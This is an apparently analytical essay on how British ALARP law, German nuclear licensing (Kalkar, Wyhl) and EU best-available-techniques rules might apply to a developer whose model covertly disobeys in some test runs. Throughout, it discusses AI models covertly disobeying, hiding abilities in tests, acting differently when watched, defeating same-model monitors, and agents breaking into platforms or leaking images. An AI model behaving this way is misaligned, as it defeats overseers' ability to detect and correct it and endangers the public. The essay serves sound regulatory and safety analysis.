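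Courts will weigh whether an employer should have stopped an activity altogether, but they have been slow to require it. In the Court of Appeal's decision in the window cleaner's case, Lord Justice Denning said that employers who could not afford adequate safeguards should not ask men to do the work at all. The House of Lords avoided that conclusion by deciding the case on the wedges. In Latimer v AEC (1953), it held that an employer did not have to close a factory after a flood left the floor slippery.

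HSE can reject a design or prevent further work if a project does not reduce risk enough. But it accepts that it could not block a design the business needs to achieve its essential purpose. It would then ask only how to reduce that design's risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare. An AI company might say that its essential purpose is to build the most capable model possible. HSE could answer that the company's purpose is to supply useful AI, for which other designs exist.

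### Does section 3 reach AI developers?

The wording of section 3 is broad enough to cover AI developers. A company that employs people in Great Britain and trains or sells a model there is an employer conducting an undertaking, and its users and the wider public are people outside its employment who may be affected by that undertaking. But no reported case appears to have applied the section to an AI developer.

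The section covers only risks to health and safety. Most incidents of AI agents misbehaving in 2026 would fall outside it, because breaking into a software platform or posting users' images online mainly threatens data, privacy and property. The section could apply to a model that disabled a hospital's systems or helped someone make a pathogen. The Act's definition of personal injury includes damage to a person's mental condition, so the section might also apply to a chatbot that pushed a vulnerable user towards self-harm.

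A prosecutor would face other difficulties. HSE expects employers to deal with risks that they can control or mitigate, and a developer might argue that it cannot control what customers do with its model. This argument is weaker when the harm occurs because the model acts against its instructions, and weaker still when the model runs on the developer's computers. The Act also applies mainly within Great Britain, while many leading developers train their models in the United States. It is unclear whether serving British customers from abroad would bring a developer within the Act.

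HSE's 2024 statement of its regulatory approach to AI treats the 1974 Act as applying to AI because the Act sets goals and does not depend on a particular technology. Where AI affects health and safety, HSE expects a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including controls against cyberattacks. The statement concentrates on AI in workplaces and on HSE's existing responsibilities. It leaves open what the developer of a general-purpose model would have to do about covert disobedience.

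### The example developer's defence

Suppose the example developer is based in Britain and releases its model after the best published training, but without the £200 million measure. The prosecution would first have to prove that the release exposed the public to a material risk. It could do this before any disaster happened, but showing that the model covertly disobeyed in 0.5% of test runs would not be enough, because many disobedient acts endanger nobody. The prosecution's best evidence might be the company's internal documents. If executives had discussed a disaster that could kill 10,000 people and worked out the cost of a measure to make it less likely, they would struggle to dismiss the risk as fanciful.

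The company would then have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Good training would not be enough. The company would need evidence of how likely the disaster was, how far the measure would have reduced the risk and why the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate. Test records and outside evaluations could help, especially if they dated from before the release. The company would also have to support its cost figure. Asquith counted time as part of the sacrifice, so the cost of delay can be included, but the company would have to show what losses the delay would cause and subtract any benefits, such as fewer failures after launch. A company that had never estimated the risk would be in the same position as the Coal Board in 1949.

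The company could rely on Marshall v Gotham. The measure would halve the yearly chance of disaster without removing it, much as props would have given the miners only partial protection, and it might encourage people to trust the model too much. But slickenside was a rare fault that nobody could find in advance, whereas the company has already observed covert disobedience in its own tests. The potential loss is also far greater than the death of one miner. HSE believes that accidents that kill many people at once should be given extra weight in deciding what is reasonably practicable, although the courts have not ruled on this.

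Lord Justice Tucker's remarks in Edwards suggest another defence. The company could present a dated plan to introduce the measure and argue that it had dealt with more urgent dangers first. A court would probably ask why the company had released the model before finishing the plan. The company chose its launch date, whereas the Coal Board had inherited working mines with unsafe roads.

The company might also argue that a delay would send customers to a less careful rival. HSE allows employers to offset some risks that a safety measure transfers to other people, as when a fan removes fumes from a workshop and blows them into the street. But the fan itself moves those fumes, whereas a rival's unsafe model would result from the rival's own decision. The company would need evidence that customers would switch and that the rival's model was more dangerous.

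The company might justify skipping the £200 million measure and still be convicted. After Chargot, the prosecution does not have to build its case around one missing precaution, so the company would also have to explain why it did not limit access to the model, monitor it more closely or keep it off the open internet. Some of these precautions might cost much less than £200 million.

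## Weighing cost against risk, and the limit of tolerable risk

To prove that the £200 million measure was not reasonably practicable, the example developer would have to compare the cost of delay with the risk of a disaster. British regulators have two tools for this. One is a scale that sorts risks by how willing society is to tolerate them. The other is a calculation that compares the cost of a measure with the deaths it would prevent.

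### Three bands of risk

HSE first published the scale for nuclear power in 1988, after the public inquiry into Sizewell B. According to HSE, regulators were increasingly applying the same approach to other major industrial risks by the time it issued a revised version in 1992. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, set out the scale for hazards at work in general.

Risks in the top band are unacceptable. HSE would rule out an activity that carries them whatever its benefits, unless the operator could reduce the risk or there were exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the middle band are tolerable. People put up with them for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on condition that the operator assesses them properly, reviews them and keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, because they are no larger than the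 risks people treat as trivial in daily life.

"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that tolerating a risk means living with it while keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible.

HSE gives figures for the boundaries, but only for risks of death.

| Risk | Boundary, per year |
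|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death becomes unacceptable | 1 in 1,000 |
| A member of the public's risk of death becomes unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 |
| Anyone's risk of death becomes broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| An accident killing 50 or more people becomes unacceptable | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE calls these figures guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense. The limits for individuals rarely matter in practice, because most industries do far better. Even in the dangerous trades of agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (not counting sea fishing), about 1 worker in 13,000 died in 1999/2000.

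The figure for large accidents comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE says that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush at a stadium. An AI developer could fairly object that it may not suit an AI model either.

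The scale combines three approaches that regulators elsewhere have used separately. One sets a limit that protects everybody equally, another compares costs with benefits, and the third requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE found fault with each when used alone. Comparing only costs and benefits puts no upper limit on risk, while always requiring state-of-the-art controls could make furniture manufacturers keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. HSE therefore relies mainly on limits at the top of the scale and on costs and benefits lower down, and uses technical standards to supplement both.

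### A small risk to everyone

The example developer's disaster would kill 10,000 people. If it had a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and the victims could be anyone in a population of about 68 million, the average person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 3.4 million, well inside the broadly acceptable band. But a yearly chance of 1 in 500 is ten times the limit for an accident that kills only 50 people.

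The limit for 10,000 deaths should presumably be stricter than the limit for 50. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn circular on chemical sites, extended the Canvey Island figure to other death tolls by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths should be ten times rarer. On that assumption, the limit for 10,000 deaths is 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

HSE has not always enforced the limit on large accidents. According to the same circular, its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based", meaning risks that worried society because many people could die, though no one person was in much danger. Operators were to take cheap measures voluntarily. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn HSE circular, instead told inspectors in the Hazardous Installations Directorate to look at individual and societal risk separately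 and to require a measure if either justified it. The choice between these policies matters for AI because a model used across the country could spread a catastrophic risk across so many people that no limit on individual risk would apply.

### The formula

Inside the tolerable band, the employer has to weigh costs against benefits. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft in which Britain's pipeline operators summarised HSE's position, expresses the test as a ratio. A measure is not worth taking if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a disproportion factor. For a measure that prevents deaths, this means that the employer must take it if

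C < D × V × F

where C is the cost of the measure, D is the disproportion factor, V is the value of preventing one death and F is the number of deaths the measure can be expected to avert.

V reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of road safety schemes. This meant that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer. By 2008 the general figure had risen to about £1.65 million, and the pipeline operators revised theirs again in the January 2026 edition of UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). The calculations below assume £2 million.

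D represents gross disproportion, the test that the Court of Appeal set in Edwards. No court has given it a number, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual rules of thumb date from the Sizewell B inquiry. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested there a factor of up to three for risks to workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones, according to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025). HSE's hazardous installations inspectors used a factor of at least ten at the border of the unacceptable band.

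The cost can include lost profit, for example while a power station is shut down, but only if the measure causes the loss. If the example developer would have postponed its launch for a month anyway, it could not count the profit lost in that month. The benefit can also include avoided injuries, evacuations and clean-up costs, so counting only deaths understates it.

Neither HSE nor ONR lets a cost-benefit analysis decide a case by itself. ONR also says that such an analysis cannot be used to justify an intolerable risk.

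### The example developer's sum

Let p be the yearly chance of the disaster. The £200 million measure would halve it, so the measure would avert 5,000 × p expected deaths a year. With V at £2 million and D at 10, the most that the company could have to spend is

10 × £2 million × 5,000 × p = £100 billion × p

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected deaths averted per year | Most the company must spend | Must it take the £200 million measure? |
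|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | £10 million | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | £20 million | No |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | £200 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | £1 billion | Yes |

The formula would not require the measure until the chance of the disaster reached 1 in 500. But HSE's limit for an accident that kills just 50 people is 1 in 5,000, a tenth of that. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the company could show by arithmetic that it need not act on a risk that HSE regards as unacceptable.

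This happens because the calculation is applied outside the range HSE designed it for. HSE normally runs cost-benefit analyses for risks in the tolerable band. For unacceptable risks, the withdrawn circular on chemical sites required operators to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost", which amounts to a very high or even infinite value of D. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, the measure would be worth £2 million in averted deaths, so the company would have to pay for it only if D exceeded 100.

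The result also depends on an accounting assumption unrelated to safety, which is the period over which the company counts the benefits. HSE usually spreads costs and benefits over several years, for example ten, and discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. If the measure kept working for ten years, the break-even point would move from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,700. The company could reply that it will replace the model long before then, and the regulator could answer that the measure would also protect the model's successors.

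### Why nobody can measure the probability

The chance of disaster matters more than any other figure in the calculation, and the company has the least evidence for it. Even for chemical plants, whose pumps and valves have failure records, HSE accepted that estimates of accident frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The example developer does have a measured rate of covert disobedience, 0.5% of test runs. Suppose that customers give its model a million tasks a year and that the rate holds in use, so that there are 5,000 disobedient acts a year. The yearly chance of disaster then depends on how many of those acts would kill 10,000 people:

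- If 1 act in 50 million did, the chance would be about 1 in 10,000 and the company would not have to take the measure.
- If 1 act in 500,000 did, the chance would be about 1 in 100 and it would.

The company cannot tell these cases apart by watching its model. To show with 95% confidence that the proportion of disobedient acts that cause a disaster was below the break-even point of 1 in 2.5 million, it would need to observe about 7.5 million such acts without a disaster. At 5,000 acts a year, this would take 1,500 years. Better training would make it take longer, because the model would disobey less often.

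An expert could still estimate the figure by breaking the disaster into steps, such as the model gaining access to a dangerous system, the monitoring failing and the emergency response coming too late. But each step would need its own probability, and small errors in several of them would multiply.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Some researchers have nevertheless proposed limits like HSE's for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. A regulator or developer would set the highest acceptable chance of a given harm, and no developer could release a model that exceeded it. Most developers' safety policies instead use capability thresholds, which require safeguards once a model has a given ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's proposal to base the first shared threshold on whether people can still monitor a model is closer to a capability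 threshold. The EU's Code of Practice lets developers choose their own criteria, but under Measure 4.2 they may proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable.

A risk threshold specifies how much danger is tolerable, which is what the public cares about. It also lets people compare industries and ask why an AI company should be allowed to impose a risk that a chemical works may not. A capability threshold doesn't specify how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place.

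The main objection is that a figure such as "1 in 5,000" implies a confidence that nobody has. ONR's practice supports this objection. For decisions about nuclear security, ONR uses a qualitative approach instead of its risk framework, because a saboteur is an "intelligent adversary" whose deliberate plans are hard to estimate numerically. A model that covertly disobeys resembles a saboteur more than a corroded pipe, because its behaviour may depend on whether it can tell that someone is watching.

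Numbers can also mislead the people who use them. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues make this complaint about the use of HSE's limits in risk assessments, even for established industries. An AI company would have an incentive to choose its assumptions to meet the limit. In the example, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 500 is worth £200 million.

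A company cannot avoid estimating the risk. If it releases a model, it has acted as though the risk were low enough, whether or not it wrote down a figure. A written figure at least gives outsiders something to challenge.

Regulators can also use figures that are uncertain. HSE expects a company to vary its assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, particularly when the company relies on the analysis to avoid taking a measure. If the example developer's experts put the chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the range includes the break-even point, so the company has not shown that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the company, so this uncertainty counts against it.

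The hazardous installations circular took the same approach. It applied the precautionary principle where there was good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a measure. Good reason could come from empirical evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. The example developer's own tests would supply some of the evidence, but someone would still have to explain how covert disobedience could kill thousands of people.

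HSE says that where likelihood is highly uncertain, regulators may assume that the event will happen and look only at its consequences. If a regulator applied this literally to the example, p would be 1 and the company would have to pay up to £100 billion for the measure. The same reasoning would justify enormous spending against any catastrophe that somebody could describe. Requiring a plausible mechanism first stops the precautionary approach from going that far.

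The reply therefore succeeds only for some uses of a threshold. A threshold works reasonably well as a test that the company has to pass with cautious assumptions, but badly as a measurement of risk. The objection would apply in full to a regulator that accepted a single figure below the limit as proof of safety.

### Safety cases

In the most hazardous British industries, a company has to set out its reasoning in a safety case before anything goes wrong. Condition 23 of the standard nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case, and breaching a licence condition is an offence. Operators of large chemical sites have to submit a similar document, the safety report.

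In its argument, the company mainly has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done so. Its reasons may be technical or financial, but it has to take the measure unless it can show gross disproportion. The regulator does not have to find the missing precaution itself, as it might when investigating an accident.

Where there is no good practice to follow, ONR expects the company to list every option it considered, from the safest down, including partial measures, and to record why it rejected any of them. The company should also consider how long each option would take, because a modest measure that works next week may prevent more harm than a better one that takes years. The example developer might have to restrict access to its model immediately while it worked on the £200 million measure.

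ONR expects a safety case to rest on several independent arguments, so that one can fail without undermining the others. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks the ability to cause the disaster, that monitoring and access controls would stop it if it tried, and that its training makes it unlikely to try. But these arguments can fail together. If the monitor is another copy of the same model, whatever makes the model disobey may also make the monitor ignore the disobedience. A model that conceals its abilities in tests undermines both the first argument and the third.

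Companies facing uncertainty usually make cautious assumptions, but ONR warns that excessive caution can be counterproductive. An engineer who assumes that a severe accident will overwhelm every defence will conclude that no further defence is worth building. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a misaligned model would defeat any safeguard. Each safeguard would then appear to have no benefit, so under the formula the company would not have to adopt any of them.

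The analysis can also miss what ONR calls cliff-edge effects, where a small change in assumptions causes a very large change in the outcome. A model's ability to recognise a test could create such an effect. Test results that were reliable for one version might give the developer almost no information about the next, even if it is only slightly more capable.

No British law requires AI developers as such to produce a safety case. An employer with five or more staff must record the significant findings of its risk assessment, but it does not have to submit them to anyone before releasing a model. OpenAI's commitment to safety documentation for major training runs is voluntary. The example developer would therefore have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable only if somebody prosecuted it, possibly after the disaster.

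### Can British law require a developer to stop?

Crossing HSE's limit does not in itself break the law. ONR states that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable, and that the bands are a policy for directing a regulator's attention. The exceptions are limits set by legislation, such as the maximum radiation doses for workers. ONR also accepts that a risk can be unacceptable even though the company has met its duty to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

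The duty might still require a developer to stop if stopping were reasonably practicable. Not releasing the model would remove the whole risk and so avert 10,000 × p expected deaths a year. With the same values for D and V, the developer would have to give up the release if the sacrifice were less than £200 billion × p. At a yearly chance of 1 in 100, that comes to £2 billion. A developer that expected to lose £5 billion in profit could argue that stopping was grossly disproportionate, even though the disaster would be 50 times more likely than the limit for a chemical works allows. This argument gets stronger as the model gets more profitable, which is a serious weakness in using the cost test to decide whether to stop.

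A regulator can order a company to stop an activity even if the general duty does not require the company to stop. Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, an inspector who believes that an activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice. The notice forbids the activity until the company has dealt with the problem, and the inspector does not have to show that the company has broken any law. The company can appeal to a tribunal. Using a notice against an AI model would be untested, and hard to enforce if the company trained and ran the model abroad.

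When deciding whether to act, regulators can consider matters that are irrelevant to the company's own duty. HSE does not expect a railway to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into more dangerous cars, because the railway cannot control that choice. But ONR considers risks that its decisions might create elsewhere, and a regulator of AI could reasonably ask whether banning one company's model would move customers to a worse one.

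The remaining option is a ban in regulations. HSE says it will consider one where a risk is so high, and so hard to control, that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work. It may also consider one where society will not accept the risk even though experts think the controls are adequate. Such bans are rare. Regulations in 1967 prohibited making or using 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that was very difficult to contain. Other regulations banned raw lead glazes from potteries and kept young people out of some work with lead.

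Advanced AI arguably meets the first condition, because no known method reliably aligns it. But manufacturers could give up 2-naphthylamine and raw lead because they had alternatives. For AI, the closest alternative would be a less capable model, so a regulator could ban only models above a certain level of capability.

Nuclear regulators seldom need to ban a reactor, because an operator needs a licence before installing one. If ONR judges the risk of an existing plant to be intolerable, it expects the operator to shut it down unless there is no safer alternative, and a new plant that cannot meet the standard should never start. Germany's nuclear law also requires a licence first, and in its Kalkar decision of 1978 the Constitutional Court considered how much uncertainty can remain when a licence is granted. AI developers in Britain do not need a licence, so a regulator that wanted to stop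 a dangerous model would have to find out about it and act before the company released it.

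## "State of science and technology" and the refusal of a licence

When Germany was still building nuclear power stations, operators needed a licence before construction began. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, the authorities could grant one only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that the "state of science and technology" required. This standard is the strictest of three that German statutes use to tie legal duties to technical progress.

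### Three formulas

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision about a new type of reactor, compares them.

| Formula | What the authority has to find out | Statute that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practising engineers regard as correct | Machine Protection Act, section 3 (since replaced) |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | What the most advanced workable methods can achieve | Federal Immission Control Act, section 5, on industrial pollution |
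| State of science and technology | What the latest scientific findings show to be necessary | Atomic Energy Act, section 7 |

The generally accepted rules are the easiest to establish, because an inspector or judge only has to ask what most practitioners think. They also lag behind new technology, since a method has to win general approval before anybody must use it. A state-of-the-art duty removes that delay, but officials and judges must then decide which side is right when engineers disagree. It still requires only workable methods, a limit that the state of science and technology standard removes.

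The three formulas would require different things of an AI developer. If most companies train their models on human feedback and test them before release, the generally accepted rules might require little more. A state-of-the-art duty could add classifiers that read a model's activations, as OpenAI's do, even if most competitors did not use them. A duty based on the state of science and technology would start from what alignment researchers consider necessary to prevent a disaster, whether or not any company knows how to do it. The "generally acknowledged state of the art" in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems combines the wording of the two milder formulas.

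### The farmer and the fast breeder

In December 1972 two ministers of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. This type of reactor turns a form of uranium that is useless as ordinary fuel into plutonium. A farmer who lived about a kilometre from the site sued to have the permit revoked, and lost in the administrative court in 1973.

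In August 1977 the appeal court suspended the proceedings and asked the Constitutional Court whether section 7 was valid insofar as it allowed the licensing of fast breeders. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, a summary of the referral published in 1978, the appeal court thought the section violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. *快滋生反應器核電廠案* (1978), a Chinese translation of the German Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, sets out the reasoning behind the referral. Breeders would commit the country to making, moving and storing plutonium, one form of which has a half-life of 24,390 years. The appeal judges thought that only Parliament could take responsibility for consequences so grave and so hard to reverse.

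The farmer went further, claiming that nobody could rule out an accident that released the reactor's radioactive contents, and that breathing in the plutonium could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer. He argued that officials were weighing electricity against lives because Parliament had not decided how much of that risk people should accept, or even whether the required precautions depended on how likely an accident was or on how bad it would be.

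### Why the open wording survived

On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld section 7. It agreed that Parliament itself must make the essential decisions in areas that affect fundamental rights, and that allowing nuclear energy was one of them. But Parliament had made that decision by passing the Act, which also covered breeders. The reactor at Kalkar was a prototype, and a decision on using breeders industrially would not come before the 1990s.

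The Court also held that "state of science and technology" was precise enough. Fixed safety rules in the Act would have hindered both technical development and safety as knowledge advanced. An open formula obliges the authorities to keep adjusting the precautions, which the Court called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". Officials, and judges if somebody sues, therefore have to decide the details that Parliament left out. The Court accepted some legal uncertainty where the alternatives were impractical rules or no rules at all.

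The constitution may oblige Parliament to reconsider its decision if developments that it could not have foreseen cast doubt on its basis. The judges declined to predict whether breeder reactors would turn out to be useful or harmful, because they had no legal criteria for judging this.

### When the protection cannot yet be built

In the passage most important for AI, the Court held that an applicant must take the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If those precautions are not yet technically achievable, the authority may not grant the licence.

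An employer can use infeasibility as a defence under the British duty, but under section 7 an applicant who cannot feasibly provide the required protection may not start. Section 7 also does not mention cost, so the applicant could not argue that the missing protection would be grossly expensive.

Lower courts were already divided over how far such reasoning went. In March 1977 the administrative court in Freiburg annulled the building permit for a conventional reactor at Wyhl, in south-west Germany, because the plans lacked a casing that would hold if the reactor's pressure vessel burst. The appeal court reversed that ruling in 1982, holding that the plant did not need the casing. Both courts applied the same formula but disagreed about whether a burst was likely enough to matter.

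### The limit of "practical reason"

Without any limit, the rule would forbid every reactor, because scientists can always describe some accident that no precaution excludes. The Court avoided this by distinguishing damage from risk. Section 7 does not permit a plant to cause residual damage, but it permits a licence where nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty.

The German Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that demanding absolute certainty from Parliament would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and could rule out any official approval of technology. Assessments based on "practical reason" have to be enough. The uncertainty beyond that threshold is an unavoidable residual risk, which everybody has to bear as a reasonable burden of living in society.

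Unlike the British tolerability limit, the threshold has no number. The Court required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still as the possible harm became more serious. Benda, Joschek and colleagues (1981), in *Technische Risiken und Recht*, explain how lawyers apply this idea. The volume opens with a lecture by Ernst Benda, then President of the Constitutional Court, who treated risk as the product of an accident's probability *p* and the damage *N* it would cause. If the authority holds that product below a constant *c*, the highest probability it can accept is

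*p* = *c* ÷ *N*

An accident with ten times as many deaths would then have to be a tenth as likely, which HSE also assumed in its circular on chemical sites. This is only one way to make the principle exact. The Court did not set a value for *c* or say that the two quantities must trade off in strict proportion.

Benda distinguished three zones of risk. The state must avert dangers, where harm is sufficiently probable, and must take precautions against risks that are less probable but cannot be excluded. Residual risk lies below both, and he described it as resulting from extremely unlikely and purely hypothetical chains of events. On this account citizens have no right to a risk-free life, but they can demand that the state minimise risk. Benda conceded that even in nuclear law, lawyers disagreed sharply over where residual risk began.

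### Wyhl and the question of who decides

The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for disputes with public authorities, ruled on the Wyhl case on 19 December 1985 and settled who decides when scientists disagree. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a pleading against a different nuclear plant circulated by an international doctors' organisation, quotes a 2008 court ruling that summarises the point: the Act makes the executive responsible for assessing scientific disputes and the risks that follow from them, and administrative courts may not substitute their own assessment.

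Judges can still check whether the authority investigated properly and whether its assumptions were arbitrary. In 1998 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) upheld the annulment of a permit for the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich because the authority had not adequately examined the earthquake risk. But in *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012), a case about a store for spent fuel, the court again treated the assessment as reserved to the executive. It also required licensing authorities to consider foreseeable developments wherever they had enough data for at least a rough evaluation.

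Deference has a practical justification, because a judge who hears two experts for a few days is badly placed to decide which is right about reactor physics. But the protection is then only as good as the authority's judgment. In the Kalkar case the federal government cited almost three billion marks of public spending on breeder technology as proof of Parliament's support. A state that has invested so much in an industry has reasons to judge its safety leniently, and governments that try to attract AI companies would be in a similar position.

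The Wyhl judgment was stricter about what the authority must consider. The authority may not simply follow the majority of experts and must take account of every scientifically tenable view. Precaution also covers possible harm that nobody can rule out, even if the only reason is that current knowledge neither confirms nor refutes a causal link. The authority must therefore respond to gaps in the science with more precaution, using cautious assumptions to allow for the uncertainty. *Gestuftes Genehmigungsverfahren, Schadensvorsorge, verwaltungsgerichtliche Kontrolldichte*, a 1986 article on the judgment, discusses its ideas on precaution and judicial review because they were influencing law outside the nuclear field.

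### The example developer applies for a licence

Suppose a German-style statute required a licence to release an advanced model, and the example developer applied for one. The authority would have to decide whether the disaster can be excluded under the standard of practical reason, although nobody can explain why the developer's model still covertly disobeys in 0.5% of test runs.

The company's lawyers would first argue that an AI system can disobey without causing a disaster. Reactor pumps and valves fail too, and a plant can still get a licence if its other defences prevent those failures from harming anyone. Nobody has observed the sequence of failures that would turn a disobedient act into a catastrophe, so the company could call it the kind of hypothetical chain of events that Benda assigned to the residual risk. It could add that the Kalkar judges accepted the use of simulations to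 estimate accidents where experience is lacking, and refused to require certainty before a technology is used.

An opponent would answer that the sequence has already begun. Tests have shown that this model sometimes disobeys covertly, and because the causes are unknown, nobody can say whether this will stay rare when the model faces an important task. Under Wyhl, this ignorance calls for further precaution. Marburger (1981), a law professor, adds that even a remote possibility of harm can exceptionally count as a danger, and a risk to 10,000 lives would be a strong candidate for that exception. The risk is also hard to describe as unavoidable when a known measure would halve it. The measure's £200 million cost would not excuse the company from taking it, though in Britain it might.

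On these facts the opponent has the better case. The company's comparison with pumps and valves would succeed only if its other defences were strong enough. Suppose again that the model commits 5,000 disobedient acts a year. If the authority wanted to keep the yearly chance of disaster below one in a million, an illustrative limit, fewer than one such act in five billion could lead to disaster. No test could directly confirm such a low rate.

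The company might still satisfy the authority by showing that the model cannot reach anything capable of killing thousands of people, however it behaves. That argument would rest on the design of networks and access controls, which engineers understand much better than they understand the model. It would support a licence for restricted use, such as work on isolated computers, more readily than one for general release. Paying for the £200 million measure would not be enough on its own, because it would only halve a probability that is unknown.

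### What has to exist first

A rule of this kind presupposes that the activity is banned without a licence. Section 7 required a licence to build, run or significantly alter a plant, so the authorities could examine a reactor's design before construction began. They could not examine an AI model's behaviour in the same way, because it appears only after training. An authority would therefore need to control training and internal use as well as release, especially since some of OpenAI's agents caused trouble before any customer used them.

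German nuclear law already licensed reactors in stages, but Kalkar shows that a refusal can still come after the builders have spent their money. By 1978 the project had cost about 1.2 billion marks and needed another 1.7 billion. *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, records that the builders finished the reactor in 1985 but never obtained permission to start it up, because the party governing the state had decided to abandon nuclear energy. The project ended in March 1991, and the builders lost their investment even though the formula had allowed construction. An AI developer that had already paid for a training run would press hard for permission to use the result, so an authority that meant to refuse would do better to refuse early.

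The authority would also need enough expertise to judge the evidence for itself. Courts defer to its view of the science, so nobody else would correct a weak assessment if the authority had investigated properly and avoided arbitrary assumptions.

German regulators had measurable standards for at least part of their task. Benda cites radiation dose limits, which the Federal Administrative Court treated as the point where the required precautions ended and the residual radiation risk began. Engineers could inspect the steel pressure vessel at Wyhl for cracks and calculate the loads it would bear. Alignment research has no accepted limit for covert disobedience and no accepted way to infer behaviour in use from behaviour in tests.

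Experts need not agree completely, because the Wyhl judgment sets out how the authority should handle dissent. But someone must be able to say which precautions would be sufficient, and for advanced AI nobody yet can. An authority that took the most pessimistic tenable view would refuse a licence to every advanced model with access to dangerous systems. One that gave more weight to the absence of any disaster so far might approve most of them, and a court would struggle to call either choice arbitrary.

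Refusing every applicant would not amount to the zero-risk demand that the Constitutional Court rejected, because the refusals would end once an adequate method existed. Until then, they would work as a general ban on advanced AI. The Court's principle that Parliament must take the essential decisions suggests that Parliament would have to choose such a ban, and that officials should not impose it by interpreting an open formula.

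German citizens probably could not force that decision through the courts. According to Benda, the constitution obliges the state to protect life and health even against harm that is only remotely likely. In a case about aircraft noise at Düsseldorf, the Constitutional Court thought people might be able to complain directly that Parliament had failed to act, but the complaint was unsuccessful. The Kalkar decision leaves the choice under uncertainty mainly to Parliament and the government.

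## Best available techniques in environmental law

Under the Kalkar judgment, a nuclear plant may not start if nobody can yet build the protection it needs. European pollution law, by contrast, usually lets a factory open if its operator uses the best available techniques (BAT). The law accepts the pollution that remains unless it is too much for the surrounding air or water.

The European Union's rules on best available techniques are in the Industrial Emissions Directive, which it adopted in 2010 and amended in 2024. The current text is *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers listed activities such as power generation, metal production and intensive pig farming. AI development is not listed, so the directive can serve only as a model.

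### What the three words mean

Article 3(10) defines each word of the phrase separately.

"Techniques" covers both the technology and the way an operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and decommissions the installation, so a filter and a maintenance schedule can both be techniques.

A technique is "available" if industry has developed it on a scale that allows the sector to use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages, and if the operator has reasonable access to it. The technique need not be used or produced in the EU, so a filter proven only in Japan could set the standard for a steelworks in Spain. The original text, the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), likewise did not require use inside the member state concerned.

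"Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and the 2024 amendment added human health and climate protection. The alkali works of St Helens kept acid out of the air and then poured it into a brook, which shows why the definition covers the environment as a whole.

Cost therefore matters before anyone considers a particular factory. The British duty depends on how the cost of a measure compares with the risk at one employer's site, whereas the definition of BAT depends on what a whole sector could viably adopt. Annex III of the European Union's directive lists criteria for choosing BAT, including whether comparable processes have succeeded "on an industrial scale", a criterion that a promising laboratory result does not meet.

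### From shared data to a permit

The European Commission starts by organising an exchange of information between member states, the industries concerned, environmental and health groups, and the European Chemicals Agency. The participants collect emission figures from working plants and data on costs, monitoring and side effects. Companies can choose to share their trade secrets only with the Commission and with officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Other participants normally see only anonymised figures.

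The result is a BAT reference document, which describes the techniques in use, the emissions they produce and any promising new techniques. The document is not legally binding, but the Commission adopts its key findings, the BAT conclusions, in a formal decision, and the authorities that issue permits must then use them as their reference.

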